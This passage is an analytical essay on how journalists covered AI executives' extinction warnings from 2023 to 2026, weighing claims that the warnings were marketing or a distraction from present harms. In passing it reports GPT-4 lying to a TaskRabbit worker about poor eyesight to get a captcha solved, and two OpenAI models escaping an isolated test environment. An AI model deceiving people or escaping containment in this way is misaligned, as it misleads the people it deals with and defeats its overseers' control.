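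An earlier event also supports his impressions. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI after disagreeing about its direction, as Time later recounted. Leaving a leading laboratory requires giving up more than talking to a reporter does, although it also made them the founders of a rival company.

Roose's portrait of Anthropic was favourable overall. He explained its main safety technique, Constitutional AI, in which developers give a model a written list of principles and a second model judges how well the first one follows them. Readers could learn from this what the company was doing about a chatbot that might misbehave, but not whether a far more capable system might kill everyone or whether a list of principles would stop it.

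### Inside OpenAI

Steven Levy's "What OpenAI Really Wants" was the cover story of Wired's October issue. Levy had known Altman for some time and, according to the newsletter cncentrate, had been spending a lot of time with him and the OpenAI team. A reporter who knew Altman before ChatGPT can judge whether his fears are new, but also has a relationship with him to lose.

Ross Andersen's profile for the Atlantic, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, begins on a Monday morning in April with Altman telling him about a dangerous AI that OpenAI had built and would never release. Altman later said his employees often lost sleep over systems they might one day release without fully understanding their dangers. He himself looked relaxed, with one heel on the edge of his swivel chair.

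The scene is striking, but the reader depends completely on Altman's account, because outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model. Altman ran the company that had built it, and his story makes OpenAI look both technically ahead of its rivals and responsible enough to hold back. The Atlantic's subtitle mixes admiration and alarm, describing Altman's quest as "ambitious, ingenious, terrifying". Andersen's title, though, is a fair question about whether Altman understood his own work, which his relaxed manner did not settle.

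Journalists disagreed about how frightened Altman was. Metz's headline in March described him as unworried, and he looked at ease when Andersen met him in April. In June, Rachel Shin compiled his quotations for Fortune under a headline, still listed on the topic page Fortune's *Sam Altman*, that described his "descent into sleepless panic". By November, Altman was telling Time that the risk had gone down. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in Altman, but an editor could also support either portrait by choosing different quotations.

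### The comparison with Oppenheimer

In September 2023, New York magazine ran a profile of Altman titled *The Oppenheimer of Our Age* (Weil, 2023). J. Robert Oppenheimer was the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and a film about him had been a success that summer.

Altman had been encouraging the comparison to Oppenheimer for years. The journalist Andrew Marantz, who used it with Ronan Farrow in a later investigation, explained why in the WNYC Studios radio interview *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. He said that Altman "compares himself to Oppenheimer" and cited an email from May 2015, before OpenAI existed, in which Altman told Elon Musk that the world needed a Manhattan Project for AI.

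A writer who compares Altman to Oppenheimer accepts that AI could be as consequential as nuclear weapons. The comparison also suggests a justification for building it. The scientists at Los Alamos believed they had to build the bomb before the Nazis did, and Marantz said that in Altman's version the enemy was China or Google. A former employee described OpenAI's reasoning to Time in similar terms: "The safety mission requires that you win." Altman disputes that OpenAI has to outpace its rivals to do its job.

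The comparison with Oppenheimer is also somewhat flattering, because people remember him as a brilliant man who agonised over what he had made. But it fits Altman poorly. Oppenheimer worked for a government at war and had no product to sell. Altman did once hope for public money, but told Time that he found the chances of getting it were "exactly zero". Oppenheimer was also an eminent physicist, while David Remnick, the editor of the New Yorker, noted that Farrow and Marantz describe Altman as having rather little knowledge of computer science. Altman's talent is for bringing researchers and investors together. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, would be a closer, if less glamorous, parallel.

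The biggest difference is that the scientists exploded a test bomb in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, after which nobody could doubt the weapon's power. Nobody would want to run an equivalent test for extinction by AI, so the comparison makes the warning seem as well proven as the bomb's power was.

The comparison to Oppenheimer can also be read as criticism. His work killed many people, and governments never left nuclear weapons to private companies. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had themselves drawn on the nuclear precedent in May when they proposed an international inspectorate. A reader who takes the analogy seriously could easily conclude that Altman should not be in charge of the technology.

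Weil's profile of Altman in New York magazine, *The Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), is closer to skepticism than to hero worship. According to the standfirst, Altman insists his AI "could destroy civilization even as he hastens its advancement", and readers may not know enough about him. Weil opens with Altman on stage at a wisdom conference in San Francisco beside the Buddhist teacher Jack Kornfield, who had come to vouch for his character. Kornfield calls him "very much a servant leader" and recalls discussing with him how to build compassion into AI, but the scene makes this endorsement look rather thin. Weil asks how safe anyone should feel about a young man in "charcoal Chelsea boots" who appeared to control how AI would enter the world.

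Fortune (2023) drew a gentler portrait of Altman from Weil's interview. It quoted his remark that he was "a midwestern Jew from an awkward childhood at best", and could never have imagined running such an important project. Fortune called him a grown-up "boy genius" and treated the remark as evidence of modesty, but left out the doubts Weil had raised about him.

### Time's CEO of the Year

OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. On 6 December Time named him CEO of the Year, a title the magazine had newly created, according to *Taylor Swift may be Person of the Year* (Gordon and Murray, 2023).

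In its introduction to a podcast about choosing Altman as CEO of the Year, TIME (2023) called him the face of what was perhaps "the most exciting technological shift" in human history. *CEO of the Year 2023*, the article Bajekal (2023) wrote with her colleague Billy Perrigo, is considerably harsher, though it does describe him as the "leading prophet of a technological revolution". The two reporters interviewed Altman three times and also spoke to more than 20 people around him. This gave them criticism from people who had worked with him, which most of the earlier interviews had lacked.

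Four of those people said Altman could be slippery, and at times misleading and deceptive. Two who knew about the board's proceedings said he was skilled at manipulating people, and that they had repeatedly heard he was sometimes dishonest to make others feel he agreed with them. One of the two thought he cared about humanity and was "not an evil genius", but saw "a clear pattern" of seeking power "in an extreme way". The critics were anonymous, so readers could not weigh their motives. OpenAI's spokesperson declined to discuss the firing during an independent review and said the company stood behind Altman.

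Bajekal and Perrigo also covered the executives' and employees' financial interests most thoroughly. They reported that nearly every full-time employee had a financial interest in OpenAI's success, and that staff had been about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion when the board fired Altman. Altman had a salary of $65,000 and only an indirect stake, through an investment fund. He defended OpenAI's policy of releasing its tools gradually as a way of letting society adapt, but Bajekal and Perrigo observed that the policy was also "extremely good for business". Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, agreed that raising money had been part of the motivation.

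In June, Altman had tried to reassure the public by telling a conference that no one person should be trusted with AI and that "the board can fire me". The board's attempt to do so tested that claim, and Bajekal and Perrigo wrote that this accountability now looked like "a mirage".

Bajekal and Perrigo did not test his estimate of the danger in the same way. In November Altman told them that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was "nonzero" but "low if we can take all the right actions", and that it had fallen over the past year because people were more aware of the risks and governments seemed willing to cooperate. Without an explanation of which actions he meant or what the odds would be if nobody took them, the article moves on to a coyote that had moved into the grounds of his $27 million house and scratched at the door at night. The reporters did explain that researchers had not solved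 the problem of making an advanced AI conform to human values, but they quoted no independent scientist on whether Altman's optimism was justified.

### The portraits revised

Reporters continued the story in two books published in 2025. Hagey expanded the Journal profile into *The Optimist*, according to RealClearBooks' *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business* (2025). Karen Hao, who had covered AI since 2018 and was among the few journalists to have had access to OpenAI, published *Empire of AI*. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she talked to company leaders and scientists for the book, and also to entry-level workers around the world, whom the 2023 broadcasts had left out. She wrote about the technology's environmental costs as well as the pursuit of human-level machines.

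Hao's Atlantic article, adapted from the book, drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes the article's description of Altman "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency" shortly before the board fired him. The directors had already found that he "had not been forthcoming" about several matters, including a breach of the company's Deployment Safety Board rules. In March 2023, Altman had told ABC that safety limits set OpenAI apart from less careful developers, and nobody had asked him for proof.

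However, Hao's reporting does not suggest that the talk of danger was invented. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, believed in the danger, and for that reason he told three directors that he did not think Altman should have "the finger on the button" for human-level AI.

In April 2026 the New Yorker published Farrow and Marantz's investigation, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future — Can He Be Trusted?" It runs to more than 16,000 words and draws on conversations with over a hundred people, some of them Altman's bitter rivals. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) pointed out that Altman gave the reporters numerous interviews. The investigation differed from the softer pieces of 2023 because the reporters had access to many other people as well as to Altman.

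Farrow told WNYC Studios that most of his and Marantz's sources felt they could not rely on what Altman said, even about trivial things. Marantz described Altman's appeal in the years around OpenAI's founding as "a counterintuitively very good sales pitch," in which he asked for regulation because what he was building was so frightening. Marantz thought the pitch worked even better for recruitment. Many of the researchers best able to build advanced AI were also the most afraid of it, and people who knew Altman then said he had to tell those researchers he was as scared as they were. On this account, the researchers' genuine fear helped OpenAI recruit them well before it had customers, whether or not Altman shared that fear.

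Farrow judged Altman less harshly than some of his sources did. He did not find him especially Machiavellian, and thought Altman was beginning to face the downsides of being a people-pleaser.

In the same broadcast, Remnick reconsidered his own 2023 interview with Altman. He said it had been "like interviewing a cloud" and that he had come away "not all that happy" with himself. He had asked about lost jobs and received mild, skilful answers that he could not pin down. If Altman tends to tell listeners what they hope to hear, as Farrow's sources alleged, then single interviews like those from that year are a poor way to find out what he believes.

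Séamas O'Reilly (2026), in the New Statesman column *Sam Altman isn’t another bullshit artist*, praised the New Yorker's investigation but thought even it was too generous. He complained that it did not get to the heart of the "baseline claims" Altman had made as "a media character". O'Reilly did not expect AI to save or destroy the planet any time soon, and he asked why anyone was trusting Altman. He blamed the press, which he said had become as addicted to printing dramatic predictions as executives were to making them.

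O'Reilly is right that most of the profiles, from ABC's interview to the New Yorker's, put far more effort into examining Altman than into examining the assumption that his technology will change the world. A writer who asks whether he can be trusted with a world-changing technology has already made that assumption. Farrow said he began the reporting unconvinced about AI's impact and finished it more convinced. But O'Reilly's own case against the technology is weak. He relied on chatbots' made-up answers and their trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", which were fair criticisms of the models of 2023 but are a poor guide to those of 2026. Altman's unreliability also doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. It is a reason to give his word little weight in either direction and to consider instead the views of people such as Hinton and Bengio, who gave similar warnings without a company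 to run.

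## Why did some journalists call the warnings marketing?

The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant published the best-known version of the marketing argument, *Afraid of AI?*, on 31 March 2023, two days after the March letter made the news. He asked why a chief executive would keep saying in public how much his own product worried him. He argued that the fear suited OpenAI's marketing, since the company was selling power and so did not have to worry about scaring customers away.

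Other writers took up the argument within weeks, and several revived it in 2026. They tend to conflate different ideas about how a frightening warning could benefit an AI company. It might make the product look powerful to customers, bring in investors, make the company look responsible, or make the technology look unstoppable. Each idea needs its own evidence, and most of the writers offered little.

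### Selling power to customers

Merchant thought fear helped OpenAI in two ways. Curious people would try a service that sounded scary, and businesses would buy it so as not to fall behind. He thought the businesses mattered more, because he doubted that $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriptions would ever provide most of OpenAI's income. As evidence, he cited the historian David Noble, who had studied the automation of factories in the 1970s and 1980s. Noble found that managers often bought the machines because they feared their competitors would, whether or not the machines turned out to be useful.

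Noble's history makes the theory plausible, but the managers in it were afraid of losing to a rival with lower labour costs, and did not have to believe that the machines might kill anyone. Much of the alarm Merchant quoted was about jobs too. He cited a Goldman Sachs report that AI could replace 300 million jobs, and a working paper by OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers who estimated that language models could affect at least half the tasks in about 19 per cent of jobs. A claim that software can do half of somebody's work is an obvious sales pitch, and a much more direct one than a claim that a future version might cause extinction.

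Emily Bender did apply the argument to extinction, telling the Atlantic's Matteo Wong after the May statement that the warning made the product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity". Wong (2023) called this "a tacit advertisement" in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*. But neither explained why this would impress a customer who wanted help with marketing emails. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, offered an explanation as a joke in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), writing that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf".

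Showing that the warnings attracted customers would require sales figures from before and after them, or interviews with buyers who had acted out of fear. Merchant said in an April interview that a "scary ethos" was part of the reason for ChatGPT's very fast growth, but he could not separate the effect of fear from that of curiosity or the chatbot's usefulness.

Serazio's own research suggests otherwise. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The adverts he describes promote AI for tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. AI companies seem to prefer reassurance when they advertise to customers.

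There is better evidence that OpenAI once made a model look more alarming than it was. In a test, GPT-4 told a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit that it had poor eyesight, and so got the worker to solve a captcha, the visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. OpenAI told the story in GPT-4's system card, a report on the model's training, failures and safety problems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then repeated it on television as an example of AI manipulating people.

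Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) checked the story against transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. Researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and given it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a credit card. They also nudged it when it lost track of the task. The system card left all this out, so readers could easily think GPT-4 had come up with the whole scheme.

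The essay's explanation that such stories are "the best advertising money can't buy" is a guess about motive. OpenAI might have left out the prompts to keep the account short, and the model did make up the excuse about its eyesight. The essay also goes too far in treating all such stories as marketing copy. Three months later, two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

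### Attracting investors and staff

Wong made the claim about investors in a single line, "You'd be a fool not to invest," and did not quote an investor who had reasoned this way. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which appeared shortly after the March letter, cited as precedents Elon Musk's repeated promises of a mission to Mars and Theranos, the blood-testing company that raised billions for a technology that did not work. Investors do fall for exaggeration, but Theranos exaggerated how well its technology worked and never warned them that it might be lethal.

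In *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, published by Techdirt in April 2023, the technology critic Nirit Weiss-Blatt compared the warnings to the alarm over disinformation on Facebook. She drew on the journalist Joseph Bernstein, who had argued that people who believed Facebook could swing elections were in effect telling advertisers that it could persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt thought a machine that might become superintelligent would be just as appealing to future employees and investors.

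Much of the alarm about Facebook, which she uses as a comparison, came from the company's critics. If that alarm helped Facebook sell advertising, Facebook didn't plan it. Alarm about AI could help OpenAI in the same way, even if everyone raising it was sincere or hostile to the company.

Andrew Marantz's sources have since given some support to the claim about employees, saying that Altman had to tell frightened researchers he was as scared as they were. The claim about investors is harder to check because the useful evidence would be what the companies told investors in private. The timing gives it little support, since Fortune was already writing about OpenAI's billions from Microsoft in January 2023, before the ABC interview, the March letter or the May statement.

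Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press suggested a subtler version of the argument when he interviewed Merchant for *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* (2023). He said a company could claim it needed more money to develop the technology safely because the technology was dangerous. Merchant agreed that OpenAI could make that case, but he thought it was a bad one because it depended on trusting the company to be a good steward.

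Anthropic made a similar case to investors in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. In a letter to prospective shareholders, its founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and "avoid its dangers". Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing those dangers. This is the clearest example of a company using the risk in its case to investors, though it came more than three years after the warnings Merchant and Wong wrote about.

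The filing's long list of dangers is weaker evidence, although it got more attention. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But a company selling shares has to disclose what might go wrong, and a thorough list gives it some protection if investors later sue. Anthropic would have had good reason to include the list even if it put buyers off.

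### The responsible company

Merchant also argued that OpenAI had spent years building an image of "hype-proof humanitarian scientists". It began as a nonprofit, and it showed off what its early models could do while keeping them out of the wrong hands. Journalists and academics therefore treated it as a research institution and examined it less closely than they would a business. People were ready to believe its executives when they began to sound frightened.

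In the Atlantic, Matteo Wong quoted Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns against mass surveillance. Cahn called the May statement "really sophisticated PR" from a company going full speed ahead with the technology it was warning about. Wong thought the executives were also protecting themselves from blame, as tobacco and oil companies had done. If something went wrong, the executives could say they had begged for regulation. He recalled that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right regulation". Sam Bankman-Fried asked for clear rules on cryptocurrency in early 2022 and was arrested for fraud before the end of the year.

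Those precedents are good reasons not to treat a request for regulation as proof of good character. This part of the marketing argument also fits the 2023 coverage better than its other parts do, as Altman's interview with ABC shows.

Hendrix challenged Merchant, saying that OpenAI had been more open about the possible harms of its technology than perhaps any other startup, and had published papers on disinformation and jobs. Social media executives, he said, had taken about two decades and many subpoenas to be as open about theirs. He asked whether OpenAI's openness wasn't what people wanted from technology companies.

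Merchant accepted that OpenAI deserved some credit, but he asked why its claims had become most apocalyptic, and its models most secret, just when it stood to make the most money. He also thought that a company truly worried about its product would have tested it in a few small areas first, instead of putting it into Microsoft's Bing search engine. These are fair points, and Altman's answer, that it was better to make mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low", also suited OpenAI's business. Still, Hendrix's objection is serious, because if critics treat every admission of danger as publicity, a company has no honest way to admit a danger.

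Companies now use the accusation against each other. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Altman, the main target of the marketing argument in 2023, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. He was selling a competing product, so his account of Anthropic's motives is little more reliable than Anthropic's own.

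### Making AI look inevitable

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in an Undark essay about the May statement that the near-term fear for any business, agency or classroom was being "left behind" without AI. Governments might feel the same, because if AI was powerful enough to threaten humanity, American politicians could decide that they must not let China develop it first, and so invest more and regulate less.

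A company benefits from the belief that somebody else would have built its technology anyway, because then nobody can blame the company for building it. In a May 2023 OpenAI blog post, for example, Altman and his colleagues described stopping the technology as risky and probably futile. Calo offered no evidence that the May statement had this effect, and wrote only that it was "not hard to imagine" how insiders would benefit.

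A warning can just as easily suggest that people should stop developing AI. The March letter was at least as frightening as the May statement, and it called for a pause. Testing Calo's idea would require finding out whether people who hear about extinction risk become resigned to AI or try to prevent it.

Events in September 2026 suggest that many people respond to such warnings by calling for limits on AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg reported that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", that Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and that a former British Treasury minister wanted an international treaty on superintelligence. A company trying to persuade people that AI was unstoppable would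 not have wanted this response.

### Executives who said the opposite

Most leaders of the biggest technology companies dismissed the idea of extinction or avoided it, though one would expect them to join in if such talk were a good way to sell AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train AI models, told the New Yorker that the technology was "no different than how microwaves work". Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical".

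The exceptions included Musk, who had been warning about extinction for years, and Microsoft's Kevin Scott, who signed the May statement. Bill Gates signed it too, although he had held no formal position at Microsoft since 2020. Sundar Pichai of Google told CBS, in a subscriber-only part of his *60 Minutes* interview, that one possible downside was that "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". But executives who played down the danger prospered. Nvidia's market value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

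This is strong evidence that the technology industry as a whole did not invent the danger to sell its products, but weaker evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia already had large businesses and could sell AI as one more useful product. The specialised labs needed enormous sums to build something that did not exist yet, so they had more to gain by persuading people that it would be immensely powerful.

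Some of the founders were also worried before they had anything to sell. At a conference in June 2015, months before OpenAI began, Altman said AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that in the meantime there would be "great companies". Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* treats the remark as an ill-advised joke, if it was a joke at all. Weiss-Blatt quoted a 2016 story in which Altman talked about attacks by AI and said he had stocked up on guns, gold and gas masks. She presented it as part of his habit of scaring people. But ChatGPT was still six years away, and real worry would explain the story at least as well.

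Warnings made before a founder had a product could still have been marketing, because the founder still had to attract donors and researchers. Richard Seymour pointed out in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that fear of AI was part of the original justification for OpenAI, which its founders set up to compete with DeepMind.

Altman then became more optimistic as his company grew. Shortly before the board fired him in November 2023, he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his essay "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, did not mention the possibility. Amodei published 14,000 words on AI's potential benefits the following month. If the warnings were a successful sales tactic, it would be odd to drop them just as the sums of money involved were becoming so large.

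A cynic could answer that fear helped with recruiting and then became awkward with customers and regulators. That may be true of Altman, since his former colleagues said he had a habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. But if both his warnings and his reassurances were marketing, nothing he said could count against the theory.

### Can a sincere warning be marketing?

Most of the writers who made the marketing argument accepted that some of the alarm might be genuine. Wong accepted that at least some of the signatories "seem to earnestly believe" in the danger, and quoted Bengio as an example. Calo, who counted several of them as friends and mentors, thought most were sincere. New Lines allowed that Musk and Bankman-Fried "might actually believe it, too".

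Merchant was more cautious in conversation than in his column. He told Hendrix that he did not know whether the strategy was fully conscious, and suggested that a reporter investigate what people inside OpenAI had been saying. He thought there was at least "a bit of a feedback loop", in which executives made a frightening statement and got coverage, which led to *60 Minutes* and to Musk demanding a halt, which brought more coverage. A company could start such a loop with a sincere remark and discover the advantages afterwards.

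A warning can be sincere and still make money for the person who gives it. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to collapse will earn money if she hires him, but he may believe what he says, and he may be right. She can't conclude from his fee that he is lying, or from his sincerity that he is right, so it would be sensible to ask someone who does not repair roofs.

Executives could profit from the warnings without pretending to be afraid, so the profit that Merchant and Wong identified is compatible with the fear that Kevin Roose saw at Anthropic. Proving the more serious accusation, that the executives would not have issued the warnings without the commercial advantage, would require evidence such as an internal publicity plan, which none of these writers produced.

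By 2026 some critics had stopped alleging bad faith. Coxon had insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quoted Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, saying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Seymour did not doubt either of them, but he called their warnings "criti-hype", a word the historian Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Serazio thought the warnings were part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

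This version of the accusation is easier to defend but much milder, because almost any true statement about a powerful product will make the product sound powerful.

The charge is more damaging if the danger is not real, and the critics of 2023 generally assumed that it was not. Wong called the AI apocalypse science fiction and wrote that GPT-4 had improved on earlier models "only incrementally". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told him that newer systems were "just more data and parameters". Those judgements now look mistaken, since by October 2026 Ortutay was describing systems that "solve problems beyond human capacity". The executives flattered their products by predicting that these would become far more capable, but they were more accurate on that point than their critics.

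### "Doom trolling" and the backlash

In a June 2026 New York Times essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport gave the marketing argument a new name, "doom trolling". He was responding to an Anthropic report, "When A.I. Builds Itself", which raised the possibility that AI systems would design their own successors and that humans might lose control of them. Newport compared Anthropic to a cat that leaves a dead bird on the doorstep, because the company had described a grim future, shown little concern, and gone back to working on it.

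Newport argued that if the companies believed their warnings, they had a moral duty to stop at once and lobby for everyone else to stop, and that otherwise they were exploiting the anxiety of millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He asked readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it could do nothing because less cautious manufacturers existed.

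Newport's dilemma leaves out the companies' stated position, that a careful company should be in front because others will build the technology regardless. He rejects this as an excuse, since one company's bad behaviour does not entitle another to copy it. He may well be right, but people can sincerely believe a bad excuse, so his moral argument does not show that the warnings are marketing.

Another problem with the Ford comparison is that a rule punishing companies for admitting danger would encourage them to hide it. Newport wants AI companies to talk like ordinary manufacturers, explaining the benefits of their products and affirming that they have no intention of causing existential harm. Under his summary of the essay, *Dear AI Companies*, a reader brought up the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their product posed grave risks and worked hard to hide those risks.

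Newport was less sure about motive in an interview in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), nine days after the essay appeared. He said that frightening talk might make a company seem more important, help it recruit or be aimed at regulation, but he did not know which motive mattered most. He thought Silicon Valley's culture explained more than any of them, because talk of machines replacing humanity had become normal there. The companies had "terrified the whole country", which suggested to him that they had no grand plan.

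Newport also noticed that the companies had changed their message about jobs. In the spring of 2026, around the time OpenAI and Anthropic began talking to bankers about selling shares, Altman said he had been wrong about AI taking jobs, and Amodei softened his own prediction. Newport thought the companies had then replaced that message with one about superintelligence. But backing away from a frightening prediction while preparing to sell shares would be strange if such predictions impressed investors.

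Mythos was Newport's best example of a warning that helped a company's image. He thought withholding it had strengthened Anthropic's brand as a careful developer, and he asked why the safeguards added for a general release in June could not have been there in April. Anthropic had used the weeks between to let selected organisations fix their software, which a sincerely worried company would also do. The publicity also hurt the company, because the Trump administration took the danger seriously enough to put the models on an export-control list, and Anthropic temporarily had to disable access to them.

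Capital Brief wrote that AI's founders had repeatedly told the public their product might replace people "or worse", and now seemed baffled that the public believed them. If people did believe them, the warnings were poor advertising, at least to the public.

OpenAI's own policy chief, Chris Lehane, seemed to agree. In April 2026 he complained that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that the industry needed to explain the benefits much better. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*, reported his remarks alongside an NBC News poll in which 26 per cent of American voters viewed AI positively and 46 per cent negatively. A week earlier, someone had thrown a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's house. Investigators found a manifesto in which the suspect warned of human extinction. By August, Anthropic expected to list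 public hostility as a "key risk factor" for its investors, according to a CNBC report that Gizmodo summarised.

Extinction warnings are only one possible cause of this hostility. People also disliked AI because of its effect on jobs and electricity bills and its dangers to children. Lichtenberg reported that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, months before Coxon's post, and that 77 per cent of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. Nobody has separated the effect of the executives' warnings from that of higher electricity bills.

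Investors and the public may also have reacted differently. Angelo thought that predictions about jobs might help to justify the companies' valuations while also adding to the backlash. The same could be true of predictions about extinction, since investors may want a share in an immensely powerful technology that the public would like to ban. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, still maintained in September 2026 that predictions of disaster impress investors (Marx 2026, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*), but investors were only one of the audiences that the companies had to win over.

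## Did extinction talk distract from harms already happening?

In late June 2023, about a month after the May statement, the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. The philosopher Huw Price quotes that line in a reply, *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Many people had already argued that the warnings were a distraction, but few had as much influence over scientists and governments as Nature.

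Nature's editors and most of the other critics asserted that extinction talk was distracting from existing harms, but they didn't show that it was. Their claim is about cause and effect, and researchers have since tried to test parts of it.

### The argument in print

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds two complaints in the editorial. The first is that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls to regulate them. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of risks and rules. Neither complaint explains why a legislator who has heard about extinction would do less about biased software.

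Other critics said more about which topics were losing attention. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, wrote in New Scientist that the claims were scary because they were "significantly reshaping and redirecting conversations" about AI's effects. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, complained that a "sci-fi narrative" was drawing people away from "tractable areas that we could start working on today".

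Meredith Whittaker of Signal told the news site Context that doomsday predictions overshadowed harms researchers had been documenting for years, such as racial bias in facial recognition. She made a similar case in a speech in Berlin that week. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, reported that Whittaker suspected an attempt to divert the world's attention from bias, disinformation and the use of AI to get around encrypted messaging by scanning people's phones. She later supported the accusations that Ng and LeCun made in October.

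Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, called arguing about extinction "an absurd use of our time and the public's mind space". In Mollman's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (2023), he worried instead about fake social media accounts that make it look as if everyone agrees, and about chatbots giving medical advice without a doctor's oversight. To counter the fake accounts, he proposed that social networks verify that their users are human.

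Gomez had a commercial interest of his own, as did Nick Clegg of Meta, whom Swoboda and colleagues cite for a similar view. A company selling chatbots to cautious businesses might well prefer that nobody mention human extinction, so an executive who turns the discussion to present harms is no more disinterested than one who warns of extinction.

The argument also slightly predated the May statement. Earlier that month, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter had written in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that concentrating on imagined risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" already affected, partly with data centres' use of water and energy in mind. In August, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as harms AI was already causing, in Scientific American's *AI Causes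 Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The same month, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) replied in Time that the doomsday risks were real but were no reason to stop talking about present harms.

### Finite attention

The best attempt to explain how the distraction would work was *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine article by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers. They pointed out that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about, so a dramatic subject can draw everyone's attention. The researchers compared extinction by AI to a large asteroid strike, which societies spend little to prevent because other problems are more pressing.

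Richards and colleagues thought that giving priority to extinction could weaken the response to known harms, whereas work on known harms would not make extinction more likely and might help to prevent it. As an example, they said that restricting the release of open-source models makes sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, but could hinder efforts to make AI systems transparent or to prevent monopolies.

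Unlike Whittaker, who suspected a plot, Richards and colleagues thought most of the people raising the alarm were sincere and had not considered its side effects.

Richards and colleagues' argument that attention is finite is plausible, but it does not show that talk of extinction would draw attention away from AI's present harms. The attention could come from subjects unrelated to AI, and they themselves listed climate change, pandemics and migration among the subjects likely to lose it. A frightening story about AI might also make people more curious about everything else AI does. Finite attention is compatible with either result, so answering the question requires evidence of what happened.

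### "Rogue humans"

On the day the May statement appeared, the philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan responded with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website of Howard's group, fast.ai. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and sooner. The greatest dangers of past technologies, they wrote, had come from the people who controlled them and used them to gain wealth and power, and the industry leaders who had signed the statement were best placed to do that with AI.

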